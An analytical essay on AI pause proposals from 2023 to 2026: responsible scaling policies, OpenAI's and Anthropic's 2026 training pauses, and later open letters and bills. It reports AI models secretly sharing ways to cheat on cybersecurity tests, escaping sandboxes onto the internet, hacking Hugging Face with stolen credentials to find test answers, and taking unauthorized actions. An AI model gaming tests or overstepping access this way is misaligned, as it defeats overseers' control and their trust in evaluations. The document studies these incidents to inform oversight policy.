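Daily counts of news stories or speeches in parliament would be hard to interpret as evidence of the letter's effect, because other big AI news came shortly before and after it. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and the letter made the news on 29 March. It was the newest big story about AI for about two days, until Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March to stop processing Italians' data and ChatGPT went offline in Italy.

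YouGov's three wordings come closer to an experiment. Support was 58% among people who read only the question and 61% among those who also learned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. If YouGov assigned the wordings at random, the estimated effect of mentioning the signatories is about three percentage points. Even with 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of four points, so the true effect may be zero. The comparison also covers only the effect of mentioning the letter to people who may already have heard of it, not the effect of months of press coverage.

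Government records would be more useful. Drafts of Biden's order would show when officials first proposed a compute threshold and whether they cited FLI, the companies or academic researchers. British ministers' papers could show what Sunak was reading when he decided on a summit. If the main ideas appear in drafts from before 29 March, the letter did not supply them, although it may still have made them easier to adopt. Historians could also interview the officials, but people who worked on a policy tend to remember their own part in it best.

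The fear of a false alarm would be easier to test. Researchers could remind a randomly chosen half of a group of legislative staff that FLI asked for an urgent pause in 2023 and that no catastrophe followed, then show the whole group a new warning about AI. If the reminded half took the warning less seriously, Aschenbrenner would be right about the mechanism, even if few people remember the letter without a reminder. The same experiment with engineers at frontier companies would test Hoffman's claim.

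## Pausing now or pausing when a danger sign appears

By September 2023 the letter's six months were nearly over and no company had paused. People who feared AI began to argue less about the letter and more about when to stop. Pause advocates wanted companies to stop immediately. Others preferred a conditional pause, in which a company commits to stop only if a stated danger sign appears or a required safeguard is missing. The conditional pause appealed especially to incrementalists, who seek safety through successive rules, tests and company commitments. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training, so parts of this argument can now be checked against events.

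### The forum debate of September 2023

That month Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarized the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023), wrote that the organizers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. He called the proposal a compromise that nobody really supported. A few of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did want a six-month pause, so his claim was too sweeping, but it was true of the specialists on the forum.

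Alexander sorted the proposals into five kinds.

| Proposal | When it starts | When it ends | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Now | After six months, or somewhat longer | Companies resume where they left off, with better chips |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Just before less careful rivals catch up | Nobody may recognize either moment |
| Regulatory pause | When governments agree | When a regulator is ready to judge new models | A deceptive AI could fool the regulator |
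| Total stop | Now | Perhaps decades later | Training eventually becomes cheap enough to hide |
| No pause | Never | Does not apply | Safety researchers get no extra time |

The surgical pause is a conditional pause with a deadline. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for slightly less than two years. A leading laboratory could do this alone by giving up its lead, but it would have to estimate the danger and its lead correctly. Alexander admitted that he was pleading for people to be strategic more than offering a worked-out plan.

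Holly Elmore argued for something close to a total stop. She was organizing protests in San Francisco for PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma had founded that spring. Effective altruists usually worked through companies and regulators, but she urged them to appeal to the public, which already disliked AI. She also objected to Alexander's categories, telling him that most people asking for a pause wanted one long enough for alignment research to succeed or for good regulation to take effect. If alignment proved impossible, she said, the pause would at least keep people alive.

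David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would quickly clear small models and routine uses but examine frontier models for danger signs, such as the ability to hack computers or copy themselves. The pause would last until the agency was ready. Nobody knew how much time safety work would need, and Manheim thought it foolhardy not to build a stop button in the meantime.

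Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models at the nonprofit EleutherAI, opposed all of this. She argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that the least careful researchers would go to work for laboratories in countries outside the pause. As those countries caught up, politicians would come under pressure to lift the pause suddenly. She opposed even a worldwide pause because she feared that a government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. Alexander thought this unlikely, since global treaties usually fail because countries do not sign or keep them.

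Belrose also believed that alignment researchers needed advanced models to experiment on, and that theorizing without them had produced dead ends. This is a serious argument against stopping early, but the few alignment researchers Alexander had asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. He asked too few people to be sure, but their answers suggest that a short pause in 2023 would not have left safety researchers idle.

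Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would become permanent, and he grouped earlier moratoriums by whether they had ended. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the American government eventually lifted its pause on funding gain-of-function experiments, but the ban on above-ground nuclear tests became permanent. Barnett thought an indefinite AI pause would be much worse than a brief one, and was more open to a licensing system.

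After the debate, Manheim concluded that most participants differed in their predictions, not their values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, while most of the pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. He found this encouraging because there would be more evidence over time. But evidence can only reduce their disagreement if they agree beforehand on what would count as a danger sign.

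An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory made that case in *Aim for Conditional AI Pauses*. The researcher assumed that the resources needed to destroy the world would fall by about two-thirds each year. A compute limit would then have to fall to about a hundredth of its original level within four years. The researcher considered such a ban clearly worse than a pause triggered by tests of what a model can do, and was unsure whether the ban was even better than releasing models gradually and learning from them.

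### How a responsible scaling policy works

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's published rules linking a model's measured dangerous abilities to the safeguards required before the company goes further. METR, which had tested GPT-4 while it was part of the Alignment Research Center, developed the idea with several companies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It works in four steps:

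1. The company describes an ability that would be dangerous without better protection, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability during training and before release.
3. It states which safeguards a model with that ability requires.
4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops until they are.

The halt can last for days or years, depending on how hard the safeguards are to build. If the company builds them early enough, it never has to stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presented this approach as a first step for worried companies to take themselves, and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

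OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two thresholds. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI had to apply the higher threshold in 2026 to a model called Astra. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, after preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. That uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Training and tests that met the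 requirements could continue, and the rest had to wait until staff had moved it to more secure systems. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model.

The letter's pause would have stopped OpenAI in 2023 from training any model more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its tests showed. Under its own framework, OpenAI trained far more powerful models for another three years before the Critical threshold stopped any of its work.

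### "Pauses done right"

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were the best way to get a pause. An RSP told a company when to stop and what it had to do before it could resume. Hubinger had spent three years as a fellow at MIRI, and he disclosed at the start of the post that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. He was glad that pause advocates were building public support but thought they had no coherent policy to offer.

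He expected governments to turn the companies' policies into law. At first, companies would only have to show that their models were too weak to take control from people. Once a model might be strong enough, a company would have to understand it well enough to rule out that it was deceiving its developers. Nobody knew how to do that in 2023. If nobody had learned by the time models might be that strong, the companies would have to stop, possibly for a long time.

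This plan had a political advantage over the letter. A company that thought dangerous AI was decades away could agree to it without expecting to pause soon. But the company would also give up little until a model reached the threshold, and by then it would have billions of dollars at stake.

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy and helped METR with the idea, was more torn. In *We're Not Ready*, published the same month, he wrote that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause immediately. He was less sure about a partial pause and supported RSPs as a compromise with people who saw less danger than he did. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president.

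Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, had also worked on RSPs. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that RSPs reduced risk, even early ones such as Anthropic's, because they made safeguards urgent and made a pause more likely if those safeguards came too slowly. He did not consider them a substitute for regulation. He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk further, but it would be costly and hard to achieve, and he didn't want it to be the only option.

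Christiano estimated that a very good policy, implemented well, might cut the risk about tenfold. One reader called this "wild", arguing that the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment is, which no policy can change. Christiano replied that his figure assumed international regulation. His estimate is therefore a poor argument for the voluntary policies companies had in 2023, and no reason to prefer them to a pause.

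Simeon Campos, who ran the French nonprofit SaferAI, thought the whole approach was likely to do harm. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he compared it with established methods for managing dangerous industries, in which a company looks systematically for everything that could go wrong and decides how much risk is acceptable before it chooses its safeguards. An RSP instead begins with a few dangers people have already thought of. Campos argued that if a company could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction, "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name than "responsible scaling". He wanted companies to call their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that politicians would not mistake them for regulation.

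Politicians could easily mistake responsible scaling policies (RSPs) for sufficient progress, as one reader of Hubinger's post feared. Karnofsky, however, argued in *We're Not Ready* against fighting an improvement just because people might make that mistake. Hubinger also denied that RSPs were all the world needed. Campos's stronger criticism concerned dangers that nobody had listed. A company that tests carefully for bioweapons can still suffer a disaster it never thought to test for.

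FLI's Anthony Aguirre raised a different objection in a comment on Hubinger's post. He wrote that a company that pauses on its own until it believes its model is safe still faces the competition that made it hurry, which gives it a reason not to pause and, if it does pause, a reason to resume quickly.

### Whether tests give warning in time

A conditional pause works only if the tests detect the danger in time, the people in charge order a halt, and the company complies. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The pause then happens only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), so a pause at the right moment would have to do almost three times as much good as a pause today. But this comparison overstates the case for an immediate pause because it assumes that pause is certain to happen, and in 2023 the chance that companies would agree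 to one was close to zero.

Detection depends partly on how often a company tests. Anthropic's first policy required new tests whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required them at least every time it doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Another post, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, preferred OpenAI's rule, citing evidence that in-context learning (learning a task from examples in a prompt) had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less.

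If an ability emerges over a threefold increase, starting at a random point between tests, a company that tests at every fourfold increase will run no test while it is emerging about one time in five. The next test will find the ability fully developed. A company that tests at every doubling will always run at least one test while the ability is emerging. Companies can also set the warning threshold below the level they fear, as Anthropic did, which leaves time to react even if tests are far apart.

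These precautions depend on the tests themselves being safe, and at OpenAI in 2026 they were not. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), models that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests spent weeks secretly sharing ways to cheat and eventually escaped onto the internet, and staff did not notice until late. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services.

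Astra was not among the models that broke into Hugging Face. It was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, the level at which the framework required safeguards during development, so the models that broke in had not been classed that way. Either the threshold was too high or OpenAI had underestimated what the models could do. Campos's warning about unlisted dangers fits this case well, because the framework concentrated on what a finished model could do for an attacker, and the break-in came from an unreleased model being tested.

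Christiano had expected people would probably see strong signs of dangerous abilities before a catastrophe. He has been right so far, since the break-in was a clear sign and not a catastrophe. But OpenAI got its clearest warning from an accident rather than from the tests meant to provide one.

### Who decides, and whether companies keep their promises

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives who would lose the most from a halt therefore decide whether to order it. Manheim's regulator would not have this conflict of interest, but it would know less about the models and probably react more slowly.

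Companies can also rewrite the promise before they have to act on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the leading companies' policies all set conditions for halting development but also allowed for later changes. The companies have made several such changes.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm that the risk had changed and say publicly that it was relaxing them. The exception is understandable for a company that fears losing to a careless rival, but the least careful company can then lower the standard for the others.

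In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the safeguards it calls ASL-3, about a week before releasing its first model under them. The standard no longer covered theft of the model by some employees who already had access to the systems that ran it. The change may have been reasonable, since such theft is very hard to prevent, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

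Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy went much further. The 2023 version had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The revision dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic now said it would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Karnofsky, by then on Anthropic's staff, defended the change.

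Aguirre had predicted something close to this. Hubinger had presented Anthropic's policy as a better route to a pause, but Anthropic withdrew the policy's central commitment less than three years later because of competition. Kaplan's reasoning has some force, because if Anthropic stopped and its rivals continued, the world might lose a relatively careful developer and gain very little time. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The new condition also leaves a gap when several companies are roughly level, because each can say it is not the leader, so none has to stop.

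Hubinger had expected governments to make such policies binding, but they have done so only in part. California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to meet California and EU requirements. California still allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so a company can legally weaken a commitment that it would otherwise have to keep.

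### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. It described the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) covers the start of the second, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) covers its end.

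| | Pause announced in August | Pause of September to October |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | On 20 September an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
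| Length | Two weeks | 11 days, until 1 October |
| What resumed | Smaller training runs and tests, with better isolation and monitoring | Training of advanced models, without live internet access |

The two weeks in the table cover only part of what stopped that summer. Right after the break-in, OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

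OpenAI's new monitoring system includes a small conditional pause. Software checks the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

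The September incident was technically minor. An agent practicing web searches was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of domain names, the addresses used to find websites, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run at once and then decided to halt the rest. Its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

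A week later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to provide structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is much closer to the letter's rule that developers need good reason for confidence before they proceed. But the incident had just shown how one wrong assumption can undermine a safety case, and OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

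Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had given up its promise to stop unilaterally only months before, so a company's promises are evidently not the only thing that determines whether it stops.

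These pauses count against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI had strong rivals at the time, and it said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, as several senior safety staff had recently done. If Freedman is right, employees can push a company toward a pause despite competition.

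Pause advocates can reply that each halt lasted weeks, that the companies set the terms for resuming, and that no rival seems to have overtaken them during the halts. A promise to stop for a year because nobody knows how to make the next model safe would be harder to keep. The 2026 pauses also dealt mainly with containment, where engineers could find a gap and close it. We can learn much less from them about what a company would do if its model seemed to be deceiving it and nobody knew how to fix the problem.

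The tests also played a smaller part in these halts than the companies' policies might suggest. The evidence about Astra did come from a test and led to restrictions under a published rule. But OpenAI had already suspended work because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the broader September pause followed an escape. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. OpenAI also says it will advocate international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, which would take some of that decision away from individual companies.

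### How to find out who is right

The companies could publish a record of every serious incident, showing which thresholds the model had reached in earlier tests. If most incidents involve models that had already triggered an alarm, the case for waiting becomes much stronger. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against waiting, but it is one incident at one company. Researchers could also train a model to hide a dangerous ability and give it to evaluators who do not know whether anything is hidden. If good evaluators often miss the ability, a company should not treat a passed test as permission to continue.

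Belrose's claim that safety research needs the newest models is easier to check. Experts could list the most useful alignment results of the past few years and work out which of them researchers could have obtained with models that were two years old at the time. If most didn't need newer models, an early pause would slow safety research very little. Otherwise, it would make more sense to save the pause for later.

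Without a real crisis, it is hard to test whether companies will keep a promise when doing so is against their interests, but the history of their policies is some evidence. Researchers could mark each change as stricter or weaker and compare its date with the date a model reached the relevant threshold. If companies mostly weaken their rules shortly before they would have to obey them, as Anthropic did in May 2025, a conditional pause needs a regulator who can stop them.

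## How later statements changed the request

Prominent AI researchers signed three later statements. Each statement's drafters had seen which parts of FLI's letter put people off, and they dropped or replaced some of those parts.

| | The letter (March 2023) | Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
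| Published by | FLI | Center for AI Safety | FLI | Employees of frontier companies |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Help develop the tools to control the pace of AI development |
| Addressed to | AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The US government |
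| Duration | At least six months | None given | Until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | None given |
| Danger named | Propaganda, job losses, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | Extinction | A range from economic obsolescence to extinction | AI research that speeds up beyond human understanding or control |
| Frontier company heads who signed | None (Musk had not yet announced xAI) | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | None | Amodei |

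### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's later statement left out almost everything people had disputed in the letter. Its full text, printed in TIME, is one sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no limit on training, no deadline and no standard of proof. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message.

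The FAQ *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement emphasized existential risk but did not call for restrictions. Geoffrey Hinton, who thought a pause was unrealistic, could therefore sign it. Altman had complained that the FLI letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, but this objection did not apply to a statement that proposed no pause. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the statement, although its warning was starker than the one in the letter they had not signed two months earlier. This suggests that they had objected mainly to what FLI wanted them to do, and much less to its talk of catastrophe.

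But the statement committed its signatories to nothing. A company could call extinction risk a global priority and still start a larger training run without breaking its word. The statement also contained no measures that a legislator could put in a bill.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, FLI asked for more than it had in 2023. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work would be done "safely and controllably".

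FLI's later statement settled an ambiguity in the letter, which set a minimum length for the pause and a safety standard but did not explain how they fitted together. Scott Aaronson had asked the signers in 2023 when it would be safe to resume, and FLI now answered that scientists would first have to agree it was safe. Their agreement is easier to check than the safety of a machine, because someone can survey them. The statement also dropped the letter's phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt".

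The condition for lifting the prohibition would still be very hard to meet. Nate Soares, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and those who put it above 90%. Even the more optimistic group could not honestly call the technology safe. Matthew Barnett's prediction that a moratorium would continue by default therefore applies to this prohibition at least as well as to the letter's pause. However, FLI no longer gave the impression that it would end in six months.

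The second condition, public buy-in, turned the letter's remark about "unelected tech leaders" into a requirement. FLI did not say how to measure buy-in, and a poll, a referendum and an act of Congress could easily produce different results.

Hinton signed this time, as did Yoshua Bengio. A prohibition on superintelligence restricts companies less in the short run than a ban on the next model, since they can keep improving their products until they get close to superintelligence. But a regulator would have to predict whether a model will cross that threshold before anyone has trained it. A workable law would need a lower limit that inspectors can measure, and legislators would then face the 2023 argument about what to measure again.

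### The break-in and the employees' statement

Employees of AI companies issued the next statement, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems and look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

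The employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. It argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacked the tools to slow down together. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

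Their subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of designing and training their successors, and they did not mention the break-in. Anthropic had raised the same worry on 4 June, when, according to Axios, it disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its code and became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The break-in probably did more to persuade people to sign than to shape the text, but the two worries are related. David Krueger, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand AI development over to a system that was not clearly aligned.

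### Who signed in 2026

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of the list from the day of publication. It has 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. The percentages below come from a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signers with the number of people listing each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers at launch | Share of staff, later count |
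|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted |
| Others | 18 | Not counted |

When FLI's letter had a similar number of names, The Decoder found nobody from OpenAI among them. OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety all signed the later statement. About 96% of the staff in Trask's count did not sign, but that doesn't mean they opposed it. Many of them work in sales or on products, and some may not have heard of the statement before it came out. Nearly half of the signers worked for Anthropic, so they are not a representative sample of the industry.

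Employees had an easier decision than in 2023 because they could sign anonymously and with their employers' approval. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. In 2023, most people at the companies first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. Consulting the companies in 2026 helped win their support, but it also gave companies with a great deal to lose from a slowdown a say in how much the employees asked for.

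Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind signed both the 2023 letter and the 2026 statement. Evan Hubinger and Jared Kaplan also signed the new statement, though they had wanted something quite different from the letter's pause. Hubinger had defended company rules as "pauses done right", and Kaplan had defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop unilaterally. Bengio and Stuart Russell were ineligible because only employees of frontier companies could sign. The names therefore show that some insiders supported both requests, but not how many of the letter's signers preferred the new one.

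Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI division, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, was conspicuously absent, although staff at the other companies signed in large numbers. Three years earlier, in 2023, Musk had been the most famous signer of a letter that the leading companies ignored.

### Praise for the wording

Mowshowitz called it "a masterfully worded and executed letter" and noted three choices its drafters made. They asked for preparation but left open whether to slow down now, wrote of pacing instead of a pause or shutdown, and did not spell out how bad the danger might be.

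Each choice made the request acceptable to people who could not endorse FLI's letter. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's strategic futures work, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown for people to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. All three could agree with the entire request, whereas Moshe Vardi disagreed with parts of FLI's letter.

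The organizers also published comments from 70 signers, so readers could learn what at least some of them meant, which they could not do from FLI's list.

Despite its wording, people read more into the statement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it a week later in his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He said the recent escapes showed the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI". The signers had not asked for mandatory rules, although many of them might well want some.

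### Soares's complaint

In a clause-by-clause response to the statement, Soares liked its frankness about automated research and its request for help, but objected to the opening, which says that AI could greatly improve the future though "that outcome is not guaranteed". He compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is somewhat or very likely to collapse, a risk that would make officials close it immediately, but who begin their joint statement by praising the commute.

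He also thought the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean fixing recent security failures, while many signers had in mind machines that multiply until they crowd humanity out. He considered "security measures" useless once AI is rapidly improving itself, and suspected that the phrase made the problem sound more ordinary than it is. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

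Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but believed many people would not have signed the statement if it had used the word "stop". He thought no stronger text could have attracted the same signatories, and defended the mention of security as a way to get agreement on something necessary, even if not sufficient.

They valued different things. A mild statement with more than a thousand names was better evidence that builders of AI wanted government help than a blunt one with a hundred would have been. But if the statement's purpose was to tell the public how dangerous the signers thought AI was, Soares was right that it failed, since nobody could learn from the text that some of them feared extinction. The published comments partly made up for this, but far fewer people read them than read the headlines.

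### Objections from opponents of any slowdown

Some opponents argued as if the employees had demanded an immediate halt. Mowshowitz reports that others called any groundwork for international cooperation a step toward tyranny, or attributed the whole effort to profit-seeking, delusion or sympathy with campaigners against data centers. The charge of tyranny has some basis, since an agency that can restrict training everywhere would be powerful, and Nora Belrose had given the same reason for opposing even a worldwide pause. But this is a reason to design the tools for slowing AI carefully, because a government that suddenly decides to slow it without them is likely to use cruder ones.

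The stock market was a more practical obstacle. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A slowdown that disappointed investors could hurt people who have never used a chatbot.

The government the employees appealed to was also unsympathetic. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins the race "wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). One of Mowshowitz's readers had predicted this difficulty, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers. The reader compared these employees to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons after building them and had little influence on policy.

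### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further than the statement he had signed in July, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown a group of AI agents attacking targets nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

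His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support for legal reasons (four subscribers soon brought an antitrust suit over it).
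3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The first step partly answers John Villasenor's objection that nobody could detect a violation, because a secret training run is much harder to hide from evaluators who work in the building. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But their presence alone does not slow anything down. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, McKay (2026) made this point about the whole plan. McKay also described the four international agreements that Amodei listed from easiest to hardest: a ban on the most malicious uses, such as bioweapons; tests for acute risks before release; a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement; and full pacing, or even a "pause". Amodei supported the last one but thought it unlikely.

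He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", but his figures imply a drastic slowdown. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If he meant the level he feared was six to twelve months away, developers would have to work at half their present speed to turn twelve months into twenty-four, and at a fifth of it to turn six months into thirty. He also promised that progress would "still seem fast", which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless AI research is about to speed up a great deal more, as he expects.

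McKay thought that Altman's and Musk's quick agreement should make readers suspicious. He saw warnings of disaster partly as marketing, because they make the companies' products sound all-powerful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that competition made AI more dangerous but asked why the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public.

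Karpf's suspicion of the leader makes sense, because a speed limit would be much better for the leader than FLI's pause. A six-month stop at the leader's level could cut an eight-month lead to two months. If everyone works at half speed instead, a rival eight months behind needs sixteen months to reach where the leader is today. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may still be sincere, and a plan the leader can accept is more likely to happen, but because the leader benefits, somebody else should set the limit.

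Some of the plan has since moved forward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry, and that the United States had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also outlined a law with five elements. Three would monitor companies by requiring risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow recursive self-improvement and frontier development as a whole, but governments have not yet limited how fast any company may develop AI.

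### Proposals for a pause in Congress

The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one. To justify it, the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote FLI's four questions and its request for a pause, followed by the two conditions from the Statement on Superintelligence. The findings describe the letter's signers as wanting "reasonable pauses", a stronger position than many of them expressed to Struckman and Kupiec.

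Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers but let companies keep training models in existing ones. FLI's pause would have restricted training but allowed construction, and Barnett had objected that unused computing power would pile up in the meantime. Halting construction largely avoids that problem, but it wouldn't prevent companies from training a dangerous model in data centers that are already big enough.

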